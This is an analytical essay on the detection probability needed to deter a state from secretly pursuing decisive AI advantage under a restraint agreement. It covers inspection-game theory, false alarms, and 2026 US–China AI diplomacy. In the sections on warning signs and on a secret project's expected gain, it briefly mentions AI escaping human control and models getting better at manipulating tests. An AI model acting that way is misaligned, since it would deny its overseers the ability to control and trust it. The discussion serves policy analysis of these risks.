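# Detection Probability Needed to Deter a State from Secretly Pursuing Decisive AI Advantage

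## Agreements to limit advanced AI and the state that might break one

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to pause, cap or slow the development of advanced AI. No such agreement exists. The argument for one is that AI may become more capable faster than anyone learns to control it, and that no country will slow down alone. The argument against is that some state would cheat, and that the temptation would be unusually strong because the first state to get far enough ahead might never be punished for cheating. Whether an agreement could hold therefore depends a good deal on how likely cheating is to be detected, and how soon.

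Two rival powers might agree to pause advanced AI development because both have come to fear losing control of their own systems. Each shuts down its largest AI projects, lists its big data centres and lets the other side's inspectors into them. A year later, an official in one country proposes to the head of government that they continue in secret, moving two hundred good researchers to a military site equipped with chips that were never listed. The official thinks the work would take eighteen months. If it succeeds before the rival notices, the country will have AI that nobody can match, partly because the rival kept to the pause. If the rival finds the site, it will restart its own programme, and sanctions or perhaps something worse will follow.

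The details are invented, but any restraint agreement would have to hold when states face this choice. A secret project is a state's hidden development of AI in breach of a restraint agreement.

In public debate the two powers are nearly always the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes both as facing the same problem. If American companies slow down and China does not, the United States gives up a strategic advantage. If China holds its developers back but believes that American laboratories are pressing on in secret, it has no reason to keep holding them back. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had just called for "pacing the frontier" inside companies, among companies and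 governments, and eventually worldwide. She thinks the worldwide part is by far the hardest and may decide whether the rest can work. She asks that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, for compliance to be the rational choice, though it is hard to say how much of each is enough. She does not ask for trust, and she calls perfect verification impossible.

### What an agreement would forbid, and why computing is the thing to watch

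A pause would stop states and their companies from training models more capable than the best ones they already have. (Training means running a model over enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal settings until it performs well.) A cap would set a ceiling, most simply on the computation used to train a single model. A slowdown would let development continue at an agreed rate. Wagman prefers a trigger to a permanent speed limit. The parties would agree in advance on warning signs, and when those signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before the dangerous capability arrived. Another design is the AI 2040 "Plan A" proposal.

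Wagman's possible warning signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and development practices that leave humans less able to see what autonomous systems are doing. All of these are hard to observe from outside. An inspector needs access to the models, staff or internal records, which the people running a secret project will not provide.

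Her list also includes unusual increases in computing, which differ from the other items because they leave physical traces. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, usually connected at one site or a few. A cluster of that size needs a building, a great deal of cooling and as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph the construction, and grid operators can see the load. Few companies can make the chips, so an outsider can estimate how many a country should have and look for any that are missing. No similar method works for ideas, because a researcher can take them abroad without carrying anything.

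Governments already use access to chips as leverage. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes new US restrictions of 16 November on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Overseas rental also matters for verification, because a state could run a secret project outside its own territory. In the same report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence while it tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, outsiders will lose much of their ability to count China's chips, because export records don't cover chips a country makes for itself.

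Computing power is only a proxy for the AI capabilities an agreement is meant to limit. The chips that train a forbidden model can also run permitted ones, so an inspector who finds an undeclared data centre has grounds for suspicion but still has to show what it was used for. If developers learn to get the same capability from fewer chips, a smaller and less conspicuous cluster will be enough to train a forbidden model.

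A state would consider risking a violation because it might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on rivals who can no longer resist or punish it. Having better AI than its rivals for a year would not be decisive if their armies, nuclear weapons and power to cut off trade still protected them. The usual account of how a lead could become decisive is that AI takes over AI research, so that a small lead widens by itself, and the leader then turns it into weapons, intelligence and industrial output before anyone catches up.

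People disagree about whether a lead in AI would ever give a state a decisive advantage. But deterrence depends on what a government considering cheating believes, because a leader who wrongly expects a decisive advantage will be as tempted to cheat as one who is right.

### How the would-be violator weighs the risk

The head of government considering the plan must first estimate the gain, which is how much more the state expects to benefit from an undetected violation than from complying, after allowing for the chance that the project fails. A state that complies keeps its trade and reputation, and if the pause works, it is safer from runaway AI, including its own. The chance of failure may be large. Two hundred researchers working in isolation, with fewer chips than they want and no freedom to consult colleagues abroad, may produce nothing useful or build something they cannot control.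 The gain can therefore be much smaller than the value of a decisive advantage and still be enormous.

The state weighs this gain against the loss, which is how much worse off it would be if caught than if it had complied, not counting the gain it forgoes. The loss includes sanctions, broken alliances and damage from a military strike. A government can fine or close a company that breaks a law on AI, but no authority stands above a state. Only other states can punish it, and they harm their own interests by doing so and may not agree to act.

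A state suffers the loss only if detection is timely, meaning that others find the violation while they can still respond effectively. Detection at any time is easier to achieve but much less useful. If foreign intelligence services learn about the military site only when the government announces its new powers, they know for certain that a violation occurred but can no longer respond effectively.

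Detecting a project in time may not stop it. Suppose inspectors discover the site in the sixth month. Other states impose sanctions, the government stops hiding the project, and the researchers finish the work openly a year later. The violator suffers the loss but keeps the gain, and if the gain is a decisive advantage, it can then make the others lift the sanctions. A response can deny the gain by halting the project or by matching it, as when the rival restarts its own programme and reaches the same point at about the same time. The denial chance is the probability that a response would deny the gain after timely detection.

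Penalties deter a state by making it worse off if it is caught, while denial deters it by preventing the project from delivering the advantage it seeks. The larger that advantage is relative to any penalty other states could realistically impose, the more deterrence depends on denial. Together, these factors determine the minimum probability of timely detection needed to deter the state, called the detection threshold. The next section gives the formula for it.

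### Deterrence and assurance

All of this concerns the violator's reasoning. The complying side must separately decide how much confidence to take from inspections that have found nothing. Assurance is its confidence that no violation is under way or that any violation would fail.

Monitoring can be good enough to deter a rival from cheating and still leave the complying government poorly assured that the rival isn't cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring would by now have caught a secret project with a probability of 60%, that it never raises a false alarm, and that this is enough to deter the rival. The complying government cannot see the rival's calculations. If it initially thought there was a 10% chance that the rival would cheat, a clean record lowers this to about 4%. If it started at 30%, a reasonable suspicion between rivals of this kind, a clean record lowers this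 only to about 15%. Few governments would be comfortable with a one-in-seven chance that an adversary is working towards dominating them. Raising the probability of detection to 90% would bring the more suspicious government's estimate down to about 4% as well.

Poor assurance then undermines deterrence. A government that thinks its rival may be cheating no longer sees compliance as safe, because it might stand still while the other side wins. The worse compliance looks, the more the government stands to gain by violating the agreement than by complying. A state may therefore defect out of fear, with no ambition to dominate anyone, which is the mechanism behind Wagman's remark about Beijing. The same mechanism explains her doubts about how far Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies would reach. These evaluators can tell a company or its own government what is happening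 in the laboratory, but their presence alone doesn't give a rival government a reason to believe what they report.

Besides inspection, a state can get assurance from its own ability to catch up, which is why the definition includes the words "or would succeed". If a state has kept its chips, staff and plans in order and could catch up within a few months of an alarm, it can tolerate a fair amount of doubt about what its rival is doing. It could not tolerate that much doubt if it had dismantled everything on the day it signed.

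### Where US–China diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI but have not agreed to anything resembling a restraint agreement. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. After their May meeting in Beijing, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI without giving a date. The United States had issued no matching statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* was published. Officials held a first exchange on AI in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

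Just before the Washington summit later that month, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Associated Press, in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). He meant the US Department of Justice, which can take an American company to court but has no authority over a government laboratory in China.

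The summit produced a standing dialogue and a channel through which either government can contact the other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. Both governments described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government used the term "AI" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

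The incident channel could help in an accident, but it does little about cheating, because it carries only what a government chooses to report, and a government is very unlikely to report its own secret project. Even for accidents, the rules are missing. 玉渊谭天's Chinese commentary on what the November talks should cover, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argued that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Seven weeks after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

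Bessent's aims for the follow-up were modest. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but conceded that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Bessent gave the most specific account of what the leaders had settled. AsiaOne reported him as saying they had agreed that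 humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions.

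Even on Bessent's version, the commitment concerns how armed forces use AI. It does not limit how capable a system either country may build, and a government could run the project at the military site without breaching it. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit also left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

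It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session promised for November. Neither the Reuters nor the Xinhua report from Shenzhen describes one, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published five days after the summit, still listed the next session for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

No agreement to limit advanced AI is in force, so there is no record of violations for estimating how often inspectors catch them. The figures for gain, loss, detection and denial have to come from game-theory models, experts' estimates and the history of older arms control, mainly nuclear.

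## How the required detection probability is calculated

Gain and loss are both measured relative to compliance, so the calculation can give compliance a value of 0. A state that violates and is detected too late, or not at all, receives the gain, G. Suppose for now that timely detection always brings a response that denies the gain, so a state caught in time receives only the loss, L.

If p is the probability of timely detection, the state receives G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Violating is therefore worth

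(1 − p)G − pL

and the state has no reason to violate if this comes to 0 or less. That happens when pL is at least (1 − p)G or, after dividing both sides by (1 − p)L, when

p/(1 − p) ≥ G/L.

The left-hand side is the odds of detection in the bookmaker's sense, so that a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The odds of detection must at least match the ratio of gain to loss. Solving for p gives the detection threshold:

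p* = G/(G + L).

The threshold is 50% if the gain equals the loss, 90% if the gain is 9 times the loss, and 99% if it is 99 times the loss. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) reached the same condition for arms control treaties in general, writing it as an upper limit on the probability that a violation goes undetected.

For large gains, the ceiling on the share of secret projects inspectors can miss is more useful than the detection threshold, because small changes in the threshold can mean large proportional changes in the ceiling. Moving from a ratio of 9 to a ratio of 99 raises the threshold by only nine percentage points, but it cuts the ceiling from one project in ten to one in a hundred. Larger penalties have the opposite effect. At a ratio of 99, doubling the loss lowers the threshold only from 99% to about 98%, but it lets inspectors miss about twice as many projects.

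### When a caught state may keep the gain

Now suppose that detection brings punishment but never stops the project. The state gets G whatever happens and pays L with probability p, so violating is worth G − pL and the threshold becomes

p* = G/L.

If the gain is half the size of the loss, deterrence now requires a 50% chance of detection, up from 33%. If the gain exceeds the loss, no detection probability is enough, because even a state certain to be caught would come out ahead by G − L.

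In one of Avenhaus's models, a violating state's profit grows until an inspector finds the violation, and the state keeps the profit it has built up. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. Without earlier inspections, the state complies only if the penalty is larger than a full year's profit.

Real responses would fall somewhere between these extremes. With a denial chance of r, a caught state still expects to keep (1 − r)G, and it pays L as well. Violating is worth

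(1 − p)G + p[(1 − r)G − L] = G − p(rG + L)

and setting this to 0 gives the general threshold:

p* = G/(rG + L).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so deterrence is possible only if G is at most rG + L, or equivalently, if (1 − r)G is at most L. The term (1 − r)G is the gain the state can still expect after others catch it. If this gain exceeds the penalty L, even certain detection would not deter the state.

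If the gain is twenty times the loss, deterrence requires a denial chance of at least 95%, and at exactly 95% detection has to be certain. The required detection probability falls to about 97% if the denial chance is 98%, and to about 95% if denial is certain. The violator ends up with the gain with probability 1 − pr, where p is the chance of detection and r is the chance of denial once the project is detected. With a ratio of 20, deterrence requires that probability to be no more than about 5%, which has to cover both the chance that inspectors miss the project and the chance that governments fail to stop it after it is detected.

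The table gives the threshold for several ratios. The numbers follow from the formula and are not estimates for any real state.

| Gain ÷ loss | Threshold if r = 100% | If r = 90% | If r = 50% | If r = 0 | Lowest r at which deterrence is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 34% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 67% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 71% | 100% | impossible | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 99% | impossible | impossible | 89% |
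| 20 | 95% | impossible | impossible | impossible | 95% |
| 99 | 99% | impossible | impossible | impossible | 99% |

For small gains the denial chance hardly matters, because the penalty provides most of the deterrence. But at a ratio of 9, a response that fails one time in ten raises the required detection probability from 90% to 99%. So debating whether verification could reach 90% or 95% may be pointless if nobody knows what would happen after an alarm. The size of G, discussed in the next section, determines which row applies to a secret AI project.

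### False alarms

So far a complying state has had nothing to fear. Real inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent, for instance because a permitted data centre draws power in a suspicious pattern or because a defector lies. Suppose that a complying state faces a false accusation with probability a, and that other states then punish it exactly as they would punish a violator. Compliance is now worth −aL instead of 0. If denial is certain, the state complies when −aL is at least (1 − p)G − pL, which rearranges to

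(p − a)L ≥ (1 − p)G.

A penalty deters only to the extent that the guilty are more likely to suffer it than the innocent. If the two probabilities are equal, the left-hand side is 0 and the penalty doesn't deter, however harsh it is.

Suppose the gain G is nine times the loss L, and monitoring has a 92% chance of catching an eighteen-month secret project in time. Without false alarms, the threshold is 90%, so this is enough to deter. If the monitoring also has a 2% chance of producing a false accusation in any month, the chance of a false accusation over eighteen months, a, is about 30%. The threshold then rises to (G + aL)/(G + L), or 93%, and the monitoring no longer deters. The government now expects to lose 0.30L by complying but only 0.20L by cheating.

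The required detection probability depends heavily on how much a false alarm harms the accused state. Avenhaus assumes that it does less harm than a proven violation would, which is reasonable if further inspection can clear the state. If the loss from a false alarm in the example is only a tenth of L, the payoff from complying is −0.03, the threshold drops back to 90.3%, and the same monitoring is again enough to deter. Quick and trusted follow-up inspections are therefore valuable.

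The direct effect of false alarms on the threshold shrinks as the gain grows. A 30% false-alarm rate raises the threshold from 50% to 65% when gain and loss are equal, but only from 90% to 93% when the gain is nine times the loss. The indirect effects are probably worse. Governments that have punished an innocent state will hesitate over the next alarm, leaving less time to respond and lowering both p and r.

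A detection probability alone is therefore a poor description of a verification system. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, pointed out that anyone can achieve perfect detection by treating all evidence as a violation. American intelligence agencies nevertheless used a scale based only on detection probability. Harold Brown, then US Secretary of Defense, explained in 1979 that "high confidence" meant a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation and "low" meant 10% to 50%.

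O'Neill preferred a curve that plots the chance of accusing a violator against the chance of accusing an innocent state. Demanding less evidence moves the inspecting government up the curve, so it catches more violators but also accuses more innocent states. Better technology raises the whole curve. If a government cares only about deterrence, the condition above implies that it should keep lowering its standard of evidence as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least L/(G + L) of a percentage point of detection. That threshold is half a point when the gain and loss are equal, and a tenth of a point when the gain is nine times the loss. When a violation is very tempting, deterrence therefore favors accusing on little evidence, but this is also the quickest way to wreck an agreement that every state is keeping.

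In one of O'Neill's numerical examples, an improved test raises the share of violations caught from 44% to 46% and cuts false alarms from 20% to 10%. Cheating still rises slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%, because the new test works best for a government that is slow to accuse. The government therefore becomes slower to accuse, and the other side anticipates this. Both sides still prefer the new test because it leads to fewer false accusations.

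### The inspection game

The threshold takes the detection probability, p, as given, but detection depends on someone choosing to inspect. Inspecting costs money, reduces goodwill, and usually requires the inspector to open its own sites in return. An inspection game models the choice to inspect together with the other party's choice to violate. The inspector has limited resources, and the other party may gain by breaking a rule.

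Game theorists developed these models for arms control. In the early 1960s, nuclear test ban negotiations were stuck on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. O'Neill recounts that the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of the problem. Dresher (1962) asked in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic tremors, any of which might conceal a violation.

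The smallest case has two events and one inspection. Suppose the gain from an undetected violation and the loss from a detected one are both 1, an inspection always exposes a violation, and the state can see whether the inspection has been used. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect the first event with a probability of one third. If the state violates at the first event, it gains 1 with a probability of two thirds and loses 1 with a probability of one third, for an average gain of one third. If it waits, there is a one-in-three chance that the inspection has been used and it can violate freely, which also gives an average gain of one third. The inspector cannot reduce this average any further, so when there are too few inspections, the state can expect to gain from violating even if the inspector plays perfectly.

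*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the later work into phases that follow the treaties. Until 1968 the work focused mainly on the test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then shifted attention to accounting for nuclear material, where the models had to include statistics to handle measurement errors. From about 1985 researchers had to deal with broader agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with the apparent failures of nuclear inspection in Iraq and North Korea.

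In the simplest version, each side makes a single decision. In the table below, the inspector loses 1 by inspecting and 20 if a violation goes undetected. The state gains 9 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if it is caught. Inspection always catches a violation in time, and the response always denies the state its gain. The numbers are illustrative, and the two sides' units need not be comparable.

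| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | inspector −1, state 0 | inspector −1, state −1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | inspector 0, state 0 | inspector −20, state +9 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies, but then the inspector can save the cost of inspecting. If the inspector stops, the state violates, and the inspector wants to start again. The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is for both sides to act at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. The inspector inspects with a probability of G/(G + L), or 90%, which makes the state's expected payoff from violating 0. The state violates with a probability of 5%, so the inspector's average loss from not inspecting is 5% of 20, or 1, the same as the cost of an inspection.

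The 5% comes from the inspector's costs alone. Neither the state's gain nor its loss enters into it.

### Tsebelis's objection

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argued that harsher penalties reduce policing and leave the crime rate unchanged. The same logic applies to inspectors and states. If the loss in the example tripled from 1 to 3 and the inspector still inspected 90% of the time, the state would never violate. Knowing this, the inspector cuts back to 75% in the new equilibrium, and the state still violates 5% of the time. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police.

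Tsebelis's result does not hold in Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, because the transport authority keeps the fines and so gains more from catching a fare dodger when the fine is higher. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare dodging.

Other critics have questioned how general the result is. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with more detailed payoffs taken from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) replaces the equilibrium with simulations of a finite population in which chance fluctuations matter. In these simulations, high penalties strongly reduce crime. This second finding is less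 useful here because such simulations model a large group whose members gradually adopt whatever has worked well, while a restraint agreement might have only two parties that matter.

The result also matters less when an undetected violation would be a disaster for the inspector. The equilibrium rate of violation is the burden of inspecting divided by the harm that inspection averts. If a rival's secret project threatens a country with domination, the harm is vast, and that rate could be a small fraction of 1%, provided the burden of inspecting is small by comparison. The full burden includes letting the rival into one's own laboratories and souring relations by demanding access to its military sites, which some governments would consider very serious.

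False alarms can produce the same circle even when inspections are free. If the inspector is sure the state is complying, inspecting can only produce false alarms, which embarrass both sides, so the inspector would rather not inspect. For this reason, steady compliance is not an equilibrium in Avenhaus's version with false alarms, however good the inspections are.

### Announcing the inspections in advance

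Michael Maschler had found a way around this problem in 1966, more than twenty years before Tsebelis wrote. In the two-by-two game, both sides choose at the same time. Maschler let the inspector move first by announcing a rate of random inspections and committing to it. The state then knows that the inspector will not inspect less if the state complies, so it can treat the rate as fixed and compare G with L.

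von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general proof. The inspector commits to the same rate as in the simultaneous game, 90% in the example, and the state complies with certainty. At exactly 90% the state is indifferent, so one might ask why it would comply. The answer is that the inspector could always announce a hair more than 90% and settle the matter. The inspector's average cost falls from 1 to 0.9, because no violations remain to worry about, and the state is no worse off. Penalties also become useful again. With the loss tripled, the inspector can announce 75% and still get full compliance.

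The state cannot make a matching announcement, because a government that has signed a treaty can hardly declare that it will break it 5% of the time. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, think it reasonable in arms control to let only the inspector announce a strategy. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, also see this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

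Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, modeled inspections that may miss a violation. When both sides choose at once, no equilibrium of their game guarantees compliance. If the inspector credibly announces its inspection plan first, it can deter violation with certainty, as long as each inspection is likely enough to detect a violation. For example, if an inspection finds only 80% of secret projects, even constant inspection gives a p of 80%, so no announcement can deter a state whose threshold is 90%.

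Commitment has a further limit when the number of inspections is fixed. In von Stengel's analysis, the state complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. With two events and one inspection, the state would comply at the first event and violate at the second if the inspector had already used the inspection. A restraint agreement with a small annual quota of inspections would have the same weakness towards the end of each year.

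The hardest part is making the commitment believable. O'Neill objected that models like Maschler's require a government to fix its standard of evidence beforehand and stick to it. The government would then sometimes have to accuse a state it believes is innocent and break up a treaty it would rather keep. He thought it safer not to assume such resolve unless someone could identify a mechanism that enforces it.

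Such mechanisms are not hard to imagine for inspections. A treaty can set the number of visits, give the inspectorate its own budget and let both sides watch the random draw that picks the sites. Committing to the response is much harder. After an alarm, the other governments would have to impose sanctions or restart their own AI development when both might look worse to them than more talks. A treaty can therefore set p in the formula, but r and L depend on what governments decide later.

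### How a 37% chance of discovery might be enough

A proposal for verifying a different treaty shows that deterrence can require far fewer inspections than assurance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provision for checking compliance. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, simulated a fleet of inspector satellites that would approach Starlink satellites, fire a weak beam of high-energy photons at each one and look for the neutrons that a hidden warhead would release. Inspecting all 7,852 satellites within five years would take 69 inspectors that fly alongside their targets, while inspecting a random tenth would take 17.

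Each inspection detects a warhead 90% of the time, so inspecting a random tenth gives any single warhead a 9% chance of discovery. A state that had hidden five would face about a 37% chance that at least one would be found. If the inspectors found nothing, the other parties could be only 43% confident that no more than five warheads were in orbit. Huber calls that a weak statement but adds that the 37% risk "may be fully sufficient to deter".

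Whether a 37% chance of detection is sufficient depends on the ratio of gain to loss, which he does not estimate. It deters a state only if the state's gain is at most about three fifths of its loss, assuming that detection is certain to deny the gain. That condition could well hold for orbiting warheads, because a state that can already launch a nuclear weapon at satellites from the ground gains a limited amount by placing one in orbit and would lose a lot if exposed. It would not hold for a state that expected to gain nine times what it could lose. Under the same 10% sampling, such a state would have to hide about twenty-five warheads before the risk of discovery reached the 90% needed to deter it.

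Sampling works here because each additional warhead adds another chance of detection. A state with a single warhead faces only the 9% chance. A secret AI project at one site is more like a single warhead than twenty-five, unless it leaves several independent traces.

The 43% also depends on what the other parties initially believe. Huber's calculation assumes they consider every number of warheads, from none to one on every satellite, equally likely. Hardly any government is that suspicious, and one that started with more trust would end with more assurance from the same clean result. The 37% requires no such assumption, because the violator knows how many warheads it has deployed.

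Huber's design also shows why follow-up inspections matter. The test wrongly flags one harmless satellite in a thousand, so over 785 inspections an innocent operator would have a better than even chance of at least one false alarm. Huber therefore sends an inspector for a closer second look, this time at gamma rays, and sizes the fleet to allow for the extra work.

### Uncertain payoffs and divided governments

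All these results assume that everyone knows the payoffs. Inspectors can often plan their work without that knowledge. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe many schedules that minimise the time to detection using only technical quantities, such as the chance that a visit finds something. Akira Okada notes in the book's foreword that whether a schedule deters anyone is a separate question that requires political quantities. For a secret AI project, those quantities are the G and L of a foreign government, which has strong reasons to conceal them.

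A verification system designed for the wrong ratio can fail badly. If the other parties think the gain is four times the loss, they will aim for 80% detection. But if the leader of the suspected state thinks the gain is nineteen times the loss, deterrence requires 95%, so the system will not deter that leader. Designing for the average of the plausible ratios doesn't solve this, because leaders whose ratio is above the average would still cheat. It is safer to design for the most tempted leader one can seriously imagine, who in the case of AI may think the gain is far larger than the loss.

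O'Neill built this uncertainty into his model. The inspecting government knows only the range of temptations the other side might face, and the other side cheats if its temptation exceeds some cut-off. In his main example, a poor test catches 30% of violations and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, while a better one catches 76% and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Switching to the better test reduces the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%. Yet after an alarm from the better test, the inspecting government puts the chance of a real violation at 50%, compared with 63% for the poor test, because it finds it hard to believe that anyone would cheat against such a good test. So a system that deters well can produce alarms that are hard to act on, and in the AI case that would lower the chance of a prompt response.

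Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of p. If the true detection probability is 95% but the leader believes it is 80%, the leader will act on the 80%, and intelligence services usually cannot correct the mistake without revealing their methods. Leaders may also misjudge the gamble itself, since people often overweight small chances of a huge prize. With a gain of twenty times the loss L and 96% detection, violating has an expected value of −0.16L, so complying is better. A leader who treats the 4% chance of escape as if it were 8% will value violating at +0.68L and go ahead.

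The people who decide for a state may also face different gains and losses from the state as a whole. The official who proposes the project may collect much of the benefit, in budget and career, while the whole country bears the sanctions. Suppose the state's gain and loss are equal, so that a 50% chance of detection should deter it. If the decision-makers receive half of the gain and suffer a tenth of the loss, their ratio of gain to loss is 5, and deterring them requires an 83% chance of detection. The required probability can also be lower for the decision-maker than for the state, as when a leader would lose office over a scandal that the country would survive easily.

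The inspecting side can also disagree about whether a violation has occurred. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such agreements, responded to each one. O'Neill compared the two documents and found that six of the disputes were about the facts, two were about what the treaty text meant, and two were about both. The administration and the association agreed on a clear violation in only one case, a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, even though both were American and had largely the same evidence. If several governments had to agree that a hidden data centre was training a forbidden model before any of them acted, they might agree too late even if inspectors discovered it in time.

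## What a state expects to gain from a secret AI project

The threshold formula treats the gain, G, as a single number, but a leader has to assemble it from several guesses. A decisive advantage has some value to the state over and above complying, V, and an undetected project delivers it with probability q. With probability c the project instead causes a catastrophe, for instance because its AI escapes control, and leaves the state worse off than compliance by an amount D. The project also costs K whether or not it works. If every other outcome leaves the state about where compliance would have, then

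G = qV − cD − K.

The expected gain from a secret project can be much smaller than the prize. Suppose a leader values a decisive advantage at 100 times the loss from being caught, L, which is set to 1. Suppose also that an undetected project has a 25% chance of building AI well ahead of anyone else's, an 80% chance of keeping control of what it builds, and a 25% chance that the lead then proves decisive. Multiplying these gives a q of 5%, so the prize adds 5 to the gain rather than 100. The project also has a 5% chance of building the AI and losing control of it. If one in five such failures is catastrophic, c is 1%, and with D at 250 this subtracts 2.5. Subtracting a cost of 0.5 leaves G at 2.

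If denial is certain, the detection threshold is 67%. A leader who compared the whole prize with the loss would calculate a threshold of 99%.

The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance that a lead proves decisive rises from 25% to 50%, G becomes 7 and the threshold becomes 88%. If the risk of catastrophe doubles to 2%, G falls below 0 and the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. The official who proposes the project will probably supply most of these guesses and has a reason to skew them in the project's favor. If that official puts q at 20% and leaves out catastrophe, G rises to 19.5 and the threshold to 95%.

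### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

People disagree most about the last part of q, the chance that a large lead would be decisive. Those who think a large lead would be decisive usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. They argue that once AI can do AI research, each generation helps build the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "mere months" could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He expects the resulting military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

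Much of the argument depends on that claim about nuclear weapons, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities can still resist. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade at that pace would bring a century of ordinary progress, while navies build missile submarines to stay hidden for decades. Other ways to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons include finding its mobile missile launchers and building a missile defence that stops every missile.

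A state could use an AI advantage in cyberattacks without building new factories or fleets. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that the leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. But he thought it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

A disarming strike is difficult mainly because it has to find nearly every weapon. Against a force of 400 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% would leave 20, enough to ruin any country. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to help those hiding weapons as well as those looking for them. For example, underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and faked images could contaminate satellite data. The institute thinks any decisive lead in this contest may be brief and hard to measure at the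 time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

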